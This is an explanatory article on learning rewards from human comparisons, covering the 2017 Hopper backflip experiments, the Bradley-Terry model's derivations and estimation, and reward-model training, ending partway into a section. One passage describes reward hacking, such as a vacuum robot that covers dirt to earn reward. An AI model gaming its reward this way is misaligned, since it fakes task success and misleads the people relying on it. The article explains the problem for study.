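# The Bradley-Terry model and deep learning of rewards from preferences

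## Why rewards are learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces this signal. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one, and from many such choices an algorithm infers a reward that would explain them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind scaled this idea up to neural networks. Among other things, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

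### The vocabulary, on one robot

The robot is Hopper, a standard test body in physics simulation. It is a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined by three hinges, according to *Hopper*, its reference page in the Gymnasium software library.

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the robot's situation at one instant. Hopper's state has eleven entries: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and the three hinges, and six velocities. An *action* is what the agent does at that instant. In Hopper, an action is three torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network.

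Running the policy in the simulator produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory,

$$\sigma = \big((s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_{k-1},a_{k-1})\big).$$

In the 2017 robot experiments a segment lasted 1.5 seconds, which came to between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each state and action, and the *return* of a segment is the sum of those numbers:

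$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t,a_t).$$

The return of a whole trajectory is the same sum over more steps. Training algorithms usually give later rewards slightly less weight, but this matters little within a segment of a second or two. Training adjusts the policy until its expected return is as high as the algorithm can make it, so the choice of $r$ largely determines what the robot does.

Gymnasium's Hopper robot comes with a reward function for hopping. The reward at each step is one point for staying upright, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. By default, the run ends when the torso leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from vertical. A policy that maximises this return hops to the right and never flips backwards, so training a backflip requires a different reward.

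### Writing the reward by hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, includes an attempt to do this. The researchers spent two hours on a reward function for the backflip and arrived at

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v),$$

where $b$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $v$ is the speed at which it travels backwards, and $p$ adds up torque times turning speed over the three hinges, roughly the power that the motors put in. The robot did learn to flip. The researchers judged the result a lot less elegant than the flip they obtained from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

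The formula might disappoint because it rewards backward spinning at every instant, and more so when the robot is high up and pushing hard, but includes no term for landing upright. A robot that stands still after a clean landing gets no reward. The episode is weak evidence for using comparisons, though, because it concerns a single behaviour, and the people who judged the two flips had built the comparison-based method and supplied its comparisons themselves.

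More generally, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) traces the difficulty of reward design to several sources, one of which is the trade-off between objectives. The coefficients 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 above set the trade-off between height, effort and drift. Nobody knows the right values in advance, so the designer tries some, looks at the behaviour and tries others.

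A second difficulty is that a reward has to guide the agent as well as define the goal. Rewarding only completed backflips would define the goal well enough, but a robot that begins by applying random torques would almost never receive the reward. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, which the agent also maximises. The rewards are hard to balance, and small changes in their values can produce very different behaviour.

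Some outcomes also have no suitable numerical reward. In a benchmark that simulates cancer treatment, the patient's death ought to count as infinitely bad, but standard algorithms break down on infinite rewards, so the designer picks an arbitrary large penalty. A person who compares two courses of treatment does not have to choose a penalty.

Finally, a hand-written reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent obtains a high return without doing the intended task. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) still names this as the main danger of hand-written rewards, since the designer must translate an ambiguous objective into a precise formula. Comparisons remove the need for a person to write the formula,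 but an agent can still exploit errors in the learned reward.

### When nobody can demonstrate the task

A natural alternative is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies recorded demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available. Both need someone who can perform the task. To demonstrate the backflip at the step rates of the 2017 experiments, a person would have to choose three torques 10 to 40 times a second for a body with one leg and no arms. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) add in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that, with such bodies, people also find it hard to tell whether a single action in a single state is good or bad.

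An expert may be able to recognise the desired behaviour, or tell which of two attempts is closer to it, without being able to produce it. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli based their 2012 method on this observation in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Swarm robotics, a starker case, motivated *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012). The goal there concerns what many robots do together. The designer can neither say what reward each robot should receive nor demonstrate one robot's part, but can watch the swarm and say whether it did better than last time.

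A good demonstration carries far more information than a comparison. Akrour and colleagues tested their comparison-based method against inverse reinforcement learning on two small simulated problems. Given an expert trajectory to start from, inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy on the second iteration in a cancer-treatment task and after about seven iterations in a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. The comparison-based method caught up after about 15 comparisons in both tasks, which seems a modest number for a method that needs no expert trajectory. Demonstrations also tie the learner to what the demonstrator did, as Wirth and colleagues point out, whereas a person can keep comparing attempts that are better than anything they could do themselves.

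### Why compare and not score

The person could instead score one clip at a time out of ten. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They observed this in their own work but did not test it in a controlled experiment. They did run a related test with a simulated judge that knew the true reward. On the robot tasks, fitting the network to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true returns, probably because the returns varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. The test is evidence about how easily a network can fit each kind of data, but not about which kind people supply more reliably.

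In principle, numerical scores hold more information than a ranking, since they determine the ranking but can't be recovered from it. Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can reliably provide this extra information. They also cite an experiment in which combining comparisons with numerical ratings improved the performance of a robot arm learning to hand a bottle to a person. They conclude that the question needs more experiments with human subjects.

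Stretches of behaviour are also easier for people to compare than single actions. To say which of two torques is better in a given state, a person must predict where each will lead, whereas a clip shows the outcome. But a preference for one 60-step clip over another does not identify which steps made the difference, so the algorithm has to infer that from many overlapping choices. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

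### The pipeline

Most of the methods in this field have three steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** The software cuts two segments from the agent's behaviour and plays them side by side. In the interface that Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, show, the person can answer that the left clip is better, that the right one is, that they tie, or "can't tell". The recorded answer is a *preference label*. A pair that the person cannot judge drops out of the data.
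2. **Infer a reward.** A neural network, the *reward model*, takes in a state and an action and puts out a number. An algorithm adjusts the network until the segments that people preferred tend to have the higher predicted returns. This requires an assumption about how a difference in return turns into a probability of being chosen, and the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model.
3. **Train a policy.** An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the return that the reward model predicts, just as it would with a hand-written reward.

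The two clips in a comparison usually begin in different situations, so a person may prefer one merely because its robot started in a better position. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could deal with this. Christiano and colleagues told their paid labellers to judge only what happens within the clip, and found that training still succeeded on most tasks.

The second step reduces the amount of human time needed. A person could in theory reward the agent directly, but deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. OpenAI reports that the backflip policy went through about 70 hours of simulated time. At 1.5 seconds a clip, 900 pairs amount to 45 minutes of footage, or about one per cent of that time, and the reward model scored the rest. Leike and colleagues describe the design as separating learning the goal from learning the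 behaviour that achieves it. This separation allows a small number of human judgments to guide much longer training.

The backflip run was *online*, meaning that the three steps ran at the same time and the person kept receiving clips of the agent's latest attempts. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from recorded data without further interaction with the environment.

Methods also differ in whether they use a *dynamics model*, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can use it to predict the results of actions before taking them, but may exploit the model's errors. Without a dynamics model, as in the backflip run, the agent learns only from what happened when it acted.

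### Before deep networks, and after

The two methods of 2012 already contained most of this loop, on a much smaller scale. Wilson and colleagues showed the expert pairs of short snippets, mostly of ten steps, that began from the same state. They inferred a target policy instead of a reward, assuming that the expert prefers the snippet closer to what the target policy would have done, with some Gaussian noise. The policies were simple functions of hand-chosen features, and the four test problems included balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. Akrour and colleagues had the expert rank each new whole trajectory against the best one so far. They grouped sensor readings into clusters, described each trajectory by the share of time it spent in each cluster, and fitted a score that was a weighted sum of those shares. Christiano and colleagues call these features hand-coded too,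 which is not quite right, since a clustering algorithm produced them, but the score was indeed restricted to a linear function. In both papers the expert was a computer program.

Neural networks removed the need to choose features. The reward model for the Atari games took in raw screen images, and the robots had up to dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with about four in earlier work. The judges in many of the runs were real people with no knowledge of the algorithm. Flexible reward models need more data, and Christiano and colleagues gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work. The human time rose by less than a factor of ten because they showed clips of a second or two instead of whole trajectories. They note that the built-in rewards of their robot benchmarks are all quadratic functions of the state and action variables, so a simpler model would have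 been enough for those. The evidence that a network was needed comes from the video games and from behaviours like the backflip, for which nobody had a formula.

The same inference is now used to train language models. The person reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and a prompt with one response replaces the segment. Yu and colleagues therefore list InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences in 2022, in the same category as the robot and Atari experiments of 2017.

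## The Bradley-Terry model of a choice between two options

The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two options' hidden scores to calculate the probability that a person chooses one over the other. It gives a probability because people are not perfectly consistent. The model is much older than reinforcement learning, and it is easiest to understand first with a fixed list of items, such as chess players or wines, and no neural network.

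### The formula and its history

The model gives each item $i$ a positive number $w_i$, its *strength*. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is its share of the two strengths:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j},$$

where $\succ$ means "beats" or "is the preferred option over". Dividing the top and bottom by $w_i$, and writing $u_i = \ln w_i$ for the logarithm of the strength, gives the second form:

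$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference $u_i - u_j$. This function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the difference is zero. The log-strength $u_i$ can be any real number, and machine-learning papers usually call it the item's score. The difference between two items' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first is chosen over the second.

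If three items, A, B and C, have strengths 4, 2 and 1, then A beats B with probability 4/6, or 2/3. B also beats C with probability 2/3, and A beats C with probability 4/5. The scores are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so A leads B by exactly as much as B leads C.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 to rate chess players. He called the numbers *Spielstärken*, or "playing strengths" (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), research on paired comparisons made little progress between those dates, and psychologists did much of the work when it revived. One of them, Duncan Luce, contributed so much that some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The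 Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve on a different scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a player with twice another's strength is about 120 points ahead.

### Derivation from Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 Luce started from choices among any number of options. Let $P_T(i)$ be the probability that a person picks $i$ from the full set $T$, and $P_S(i)$ the probability that they pick it from a smaller set $S$. His choice axiom is that removing some options leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged:

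$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}.$$

Suppose a person choosing among A, B and C picks them with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Under the axiom, removing C means dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 6/7, so the person now picks A with probability 2/3.

In general, let $w_i$ be $P_T(i)$ or any fixed multiple of it. When $S$ contains only $i$ and $j$, the axiom gives $P_S(i) = w_i/(w_i + w_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

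The argument therefore depends entirely on the axiom. Luce defended it by picturing a choice in two stages, in which the person first narrows the options to a subset and then picks from that subset. He argued that for a simple decision, the final probabilities should not depend on which intermediate subset the person uses. Hamilton and colleagues report that he made an exception for complex choices, where the result probably does depend on how the person groups the options.

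### Derivation from noisy scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had described choice quite differently in 1927. In his account, each item produces an impression in the person's mind, which equals the item's true score plus a random error, and the person picks the item with the stronger impression:

$$X_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i \text{ wins if } X_i > X_j.$$

The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the errors. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the errors are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. Adding the score $u_i$ shifts the curve, so that

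$$P(X_i \le x) = \exp(-e^{-(x-u_i)}) = \exp(-w_i e^{-x}).$$

For $i$ to win, $X_i$ must take some value $x$ while $X_j$ falls below it. Multiplying the density of $X_i$ at $x$ by the probability that $X_j \le x$, and adding up over all $x$, gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w_i e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-(w_i + w_j)e^{-x}\big)\,dx.$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns this into a standard integral:

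$$P(i \succ j) = \int_0^\infty w_i\, e^{-(w_i+w_j)t}\,dt = \frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}.$$

The last integral is also the probability that team $i$ scores first when teams $i$ and $j$ score goals at random moments, at average rates $w_i$ and $w_j$.

Thurstone used Gaussian errors. The difference of two Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so in his model $P(i \succ j) = \Phi\big((u_i-u_j)/(s\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $s$ is the standard deviation of each error. This has no closed form, but its predictions are very close to those of the Bradley-Terry model. If A has a 2/3 chance against B and B has a 2/3 chance against C, Thurstone's model gives A an 80.6 per cent chance against C, and the Bradley-Terry model gives 80.0 per cent. This difference would be smaller than one standard error unless A and C were compared more than 5,000 times. The predictions differ more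 for very uneven pairs. If two items are separated by five such 2/3 steps instead of two, the weaker item wins 3.0 per cent of the time under Bradley-Terry and 1.6 per cent under Thurstone.

Each kind of noise has a possible psychological explanation. Hamilton and colleagues cite a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh, who treated an impression as the result of many small stimuli. The impression is approximately Gaussian if the person averages the stimuli, and approximately Gumbel, for many common kinds of stimulus, if only the strongest one counts. With enough data on pairs, especially very uneven ones, researchers could distinguish Gaussian from Gumbel noise. But even a perfect fit to the Bradley-Terry model would not prove that the noise is Gumbel, because other error distributions produce exactly the same probabilities for pairs. Yellott (1977) proved this in *The relationship between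 Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, and also proved that only the Gumbel still agrees with Luce's axiom once people choose among three options. Thurstone had called for experiments with other distributions and kept the Gaussian because it fitted his data well. For pairs, then, Bradley-Terry is preferred more for its simple formula than for any evidence about the noise in people's judgments.

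### Recovering the strengths from choices

In practice the strengths are unknown, so we estimate them from the results. Suppose a person makes 30 comparisons of each pair among A, B and C. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times.

The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the scores that make the observed results most probable. If the outcomes are independent of one another, the probability of all of them together is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

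$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij} \ln P(i \succ j),$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. To find the peak, consider what happens when $u_i$ rises slightly. Each win over $j$ adds $1 - P(i \succ j)$ to the slope of $\ell$, and each loss subtracts $P(i \succ j)$. With $n_{ij}$ comparisons between $i$ and $j$, the slope is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(c_{ij} - n_{ij} P(i \succ j)\big).$$

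This is the number of times $i$ won minus its expected number of wins under the model. At the peak, the two numbers are equal for every item.

In the example, A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the expected wins are 30 × 2/3 + 30 × 4/5 = 44 for A, 30 × 1/3 + 30 × 2/3 = 30 for B, and 30 × 1/5 + 30 × 1/3 = 16 for C. All three match, so 4, 2 and 1 are the maximum-likelihood strengths. The fit is perfect only because the counts in the example equal the model's averages. In a real run of 30 comparisons, an item with a 2/3 chance of winning each one typically finishes two or three wins above or below the average of 20.

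There is usually no formula that gives the answer directly. Zermelo's method, which Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, analyses and extends, starts from any positive strengths and repeats the update

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_{j \ne i} n_{ij}/(w_i + w_j)}.$$

From equal strengths, and with C rescaled to 1 after each round, the example goes as follows.

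| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 2.01 | 1 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Each round raises the likelihood. Hunter shows that the method reaches its single maximum from any starting point if the data meet a condition Lester Ford set out in 1957.

Given how often each pair met, the estimates depend only on each item's total wins. Another argument for the model is that, of all the sets of pair probabilities that would reproduce the same expected totals, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Roughly speaking, they add the fewest assumptions beyond the totals. Fang and colleagues compare this with the role of the Gaussian distribution elsewhere in statistics. The argument depends on the premise that the totals are the right thing to preserve.

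Statisticians can also fit the model as a *logistic regression*, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each comparison becomes one row of data, with +1 in the column of the first item, −1 in the column of the second and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is whether the first item won, and the fitted weights are the scores. Ordinary statistical software can therefore fit the model, as *Bradley-Terry Models in R* explains. The regression normally has no constant term. Adding one measures an advantage from position, such as playing at home or, when a person compares two clips, appearing on the left.

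The slope above also gives a way to update the scores after each comparison. The winner's score rises by a small multiple of one minus its predicted chance of winning, and the loser's score falls by the same amount, so an upset changes the scores more than an expected win does. Chess federations update Elo ratings this way. Fang and colleagues point out that this is a form of stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods also used to train neural networks.

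### What comparisons leave undetermined

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. The scores are therefore identifiable only up to a shared constant. Likewise, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as strengths of 40, 20 and 10. Analysts fix the constant by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero or by setting one item's score to zero.

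Each one-unit increase in the difference between two items' scores multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-scored item by $e$, about 2.7. If another judge agreed about the true merits of the items but made errors twice as large, the fitted differences would be half the size. A difference in scores therefore depends on both how much better one item is and how reliably the judge can tell.

Even the differences between scores can be determined only if the comparisons link all the items. The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each item and a line between any two that somebody has compared. If the graph falls into two separate pieces, adding 5 to every score in one piece leaves the likelihood unchanged, so there is no basis for ranking an item in one piece against an item in the other. The graph can still be quite sparse. Fang and colleagues review results for $n$ items in which the pairs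 to compare are chosen at random. All the estimated scores converge on the true ones as $n$ grows if each pair's probability of being compared is at least of the order of $(\ln n)/n$. For 1,000 items that is about 3,500 pairs out of 499,500, up to a constant factor that the theory does not specify.

Even when the graph is connected, the fitted scores may not be finite. If A had won all 60 of its comparisons, doubling its strength would always make those wins more probable without affecting any other comparison, so the likelihood would keep rising as A's score went to infinity. The score of an item that never wins goes to minus infinity for the same reason. Similarly, if the members of a group win every comparison against outsiders, the gap between their scores and everyone else's grows without limit, even if the members beat one another.

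Ford's condition rules all of this out. It requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. In the example, A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A six times, so such a chain leads from each item to the others and the estimates are finite.

When the condition fails, the remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for extreme scores. If A has beaten B five times out of five and there are no other data, plain maximum likelihood puts A's chance of winning at 100 per cent. Subtracting half the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood reduces A's estimated lead to 1.63, which corresponds to a chance of 84 per cent. This penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the scores follow a Gaussian distribution around zero. Another option is to add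 imaginary results, such as one win for each side, which makes the record six to one and A's estimated chance 86 per cent. Regularisation gives a unique answer for any data, even when the options fall into groups that are never compared with each other, but the penalty alone then determines how one group's scores sit relative to another's.

### What the model assumes about choices

Because one score per item determines everything, the model restricts how the probabilities for different pairs can fit together. One restriction is *strong stochastic transitivity*. If $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time, and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, then $i$ must beat $k$ at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two pairings:

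$$P(i \succ j) \ge \tfrac12,\ P(j \succ k) \ge \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; P(i \succ k) \ge \max\{P(i \succ j), P(j \succ k)\}.$$

This is because $u_i - u_k$ is the sum of $u_i - u_j$ and $u_j - u_k$, neither of which is negative, so it is at least as large as either. Thurstone's model has the same property. The property rules out cyclic preferences, in which a person tends to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

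The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because it fixes the third probability exactly. The odds must multiply along a chain:

$$\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} \times \frac{P(j \succ k)}{P(k \succ j)} = \frac{P(i \succ k)}{P(k \succ i)}.$$

In the example, odds of two to one for A over B and for B over C imply odds of four to one for A over C. Suppose instead that A had beaten C only 18 times in 30, with the other results as before. No set of scores could match all three counts. The best fit expects 17.7 wins for A over B, 17.7 for B over C and 20.3 for A over C. It matches each item's total wins but not the count for any pair. Sampling error might explain this mismatch with 30 comparisons per pair. If it persisted over thousands, the model would be false for this person.

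Among $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, each of which could have its own probability. The model has only $n-1$ free parameters, one score per item minus one, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Three items have two parameters for three probabilities, and 100 clips have 99 parameters for 4,950 probabilities. Having fewer parameters lets the model predict choices for pairs that nobody has compared, but it also prevents the model from representing every pattern of choice.

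With more than two options, Luce's axiom also assumes *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. In the standard objection, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour. The model gives the three options equal strengths, so the chance of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would more plausibly still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, which changes the odds of car against red bus from 1:1 to 2:1. Luce's exception covers this kind of choice, since the commuter probably decides between car and bus before thinking about which bus.

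The error arises because, in the noisy-score derivation, the model draws separate random noise for each bus, which gives bus travel two chances at an unusually high score. In reality, whatever makes the red bus seem attractive on a given morning makes the blue one seem attractive too.

Copying every option the same number of times causes no such trouble. In Yellott's example, a person chooses from one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, and later from several identical servings of each. The overall chance of choosing coffee should stay the same, and under the axiom it does. Yellott proved that, within Thurstone's framework, only Gumbel errors have this property. Pairwise comparisons would not expose the problem with the buses, because the model perfectly fits an even split on all three pairs. The mistake appears when somebody uses the fitted scores to predict a choice among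 all three options.

### Rankings of three or more

A person may also put several items in order. The *Plackett-Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best item from the full set with probability proportional to its strength, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For items numbered in the order in which the person ranks them,

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{w_j}{w_j + w_{j+1} + \dots + w_k}.$$

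With strengths 4, 2 and 1, the probability of the order A, B, C is

$$\frac{4}{4+2+1} \times \frac{2}{2+1} = \frac{8}{21} \approx 0.38.$$

So even the most likely order comes up less than two times in five. A also finishes above B in the orders A, C, B (4/21) and C, A, B (2/21). Together with the 8/21 for A, B, C, these add up to 14/21, or 2/3, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for A and B alone. The noisy-score account also applies to rankings, since adding independent Gumbel errors to the scores and sorting the results gives exactly these probabilities.

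Researchers often split a ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. The order A, B, C yields three results: A over B, B over C, and A over C. These are not independent, because the first two imply the third. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives 2/3 × 2/3 × 4/5, about 0.36, instead of 0.38. Fang and colleagues describe this as fitting a model known to be misspecified, though researchers have worked out how its estimates behave in large samples.

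### From one score per item to a score computed from features

Giving each item its own score works when the same items are compared many times, as chess players are. In preference data for training AI systems, items rarely recur like this. For example, Anthropic built a public dataset for language models from judgments of how helpful and harmless responses are. Fang and colleagues' survey lists it as having about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, which means a typical response appears in only one comparison. The graph then consists almost entirely of separate pairs, and maximum likelihood would send every winner's score to plus infinity and every loser's to minus infinity. Even with better data, a list of scores would not include one for a new response.

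The solution is to compute the score from a description of the item. In the simplest version, each item has measured features $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ip}$ and its score is a weighted sum of them:

$$u_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip}.$$

The comparisons are now used to estimate the weights $\beta$, which all items share. Each row of the logistic regression holds the differences between the two items' features instead of the +1 and −1.

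Suppose that A, B and C are clips of the Hopper robot moving forward at 3, 2 and 1 metres per second, and that speed is the only feature. A weight of 0.69 per metre per second then reproduces the earlier results exactly, with one parameter instead of two. The same weight can also be used to score clips that nobody has judged. A new clip at 2.5 metres per second scores 0.35 higher than B, so it has a 59 per cent chance of beating B.

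The prediction is accurate only if the same weight holds for the new clip. The model gives a clip at 10 metres per second odds of 128 to one of being preferred to A, although the person has never seen the robot move faster than 3 metres per second and might think that such a clip looks like a fall. Omitting a feature can cause similar errors. If the faster clips were also more upright, the weight on speed would partly reflect the person's preference for good posture, and the model would overrate a robot that lunges forward.

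A neural network can replace the weighted sum, computing a score $r(x)$ from the item's description $x$. The probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is then the logistic function of $r(x_i) - r(x_j)$. Separate pieces in the comparison graph become much less of a problem, because every comparison helps to fit the same function. Some ambiguity remains. If each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels give no direct information about whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher score than a good answer to another.

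## Training a neural network to score behaviour from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues built a network that scores one step at a time, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a reward at every step. They added up the step scores to get the clip's score, which they used in the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula would also work with a network that gave a whole clip a single score, but that network would not provide a reward for each step.

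### From step rewards to a loss

Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the number that the reward model puts out for state $s$ and action $a$. The predicted return of a segment is the sum $\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

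The plain sum gives every step in the clip the same weight. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens, and that a discounted sum would also have been reasonable.

The network for the simulated robots had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The network for the Atari games took four consecutive screen images as input, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving.

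Each label is a pair of weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, that add up to one. If the person chose the first clip, the weights are 1 and 0. Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, a sum over all the labelled pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$L = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[\mu(1) \ln \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2) \ln \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big].$$

This is the log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model with its sign reversed, so minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood.

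### One update

Suppose the network gives the three steps of one clip rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the three steps of another clip rewards of 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3. The sums are 1 and 0, so the network predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. The loss for this pair is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$ if the person chooses the first clip and 1.313 if they choose the second.

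To see how the loss changes the rewards, differentiate it with respect to the reward of one step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} = -\big(\mu(1) - \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)\big).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so every step in a clip gets the same push. If the person chose the first clip, each of its three steps gets an upward push of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, and each step of the other clip gets a downward push of the same size. The step that scored 0.5 gets the same push as the step that scored 0.2. If the person chose the second clip, the directions reverse and the pushes grow to 0.731, because the network gave that choice a lower probability.

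If we could adjust each of the six rewards directly, a step size of 0.1 would raise the first three to 0.227, 0.527 and 0.327 and lower the others to 0.073, −0.427 and 0.273. The predicted probability would rise from 0.731 to 0.762 and the loss would fall to 0.272.

In practice, the algorithm can only adjust the network's weights $\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(\mu(1) - \hat P\big)\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

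Changing the weights also changes the rewards of similar steps in other clips, including clips nobody has judged. If the same state and action occur in both of the clips being compared, their reward terms cancel, so the label doesn't affect the weights through that step.

### Working out which step mattered

The network can learn which step decided a comparison only because it scores every step with the same weights, and training adjusts those weights using the combined gradients from many comparisons.

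In a simple example, each clip has two steps and the network initially gives every step a reward of zero, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 for either clip in a pair being preferred. In the first comparison, the person prefers a clip in which the Hopper robot pushes off and then leans forward to one in which it stands still for both steps. The rewards for pushing off and leaning each get a push of +0.5, and the reward for standing gets −0.5 twice. In the second comparison, the person prefers a clip of pushing off and standing to a clip of leaning and standing. The reward for pushing off gets another +0.5 and the reward for leaning gets −0.5. Standing appears in both clips, so the pushes on its reward cancel.

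The totals are +1 for pushing off, 0 for leaning and −1 for standing, so the network now rates pushing off above leaning. It also rates leaning above standing, but only because leaning appeared next to a push-off in the first comparison. If that is a mistake, correcting it will take another comparison. If the robot leaned every time it pushed off, no number of labels could separate the two, and the credit each received would depend on how the network happens to generalise.

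Spreading credit over a whole clip can also help, because steps that usually come just before something good acquire a positive reward, which guides the agent towards it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is why their robots, trained with 1,400 simulated labels, did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Comparing single steps would avoid the credit problem, but they found that it would have taken significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

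### What the 2017 method added

Christiano and colleagues made several changes to this basic method, most of which deal with having few labels or with how people label.

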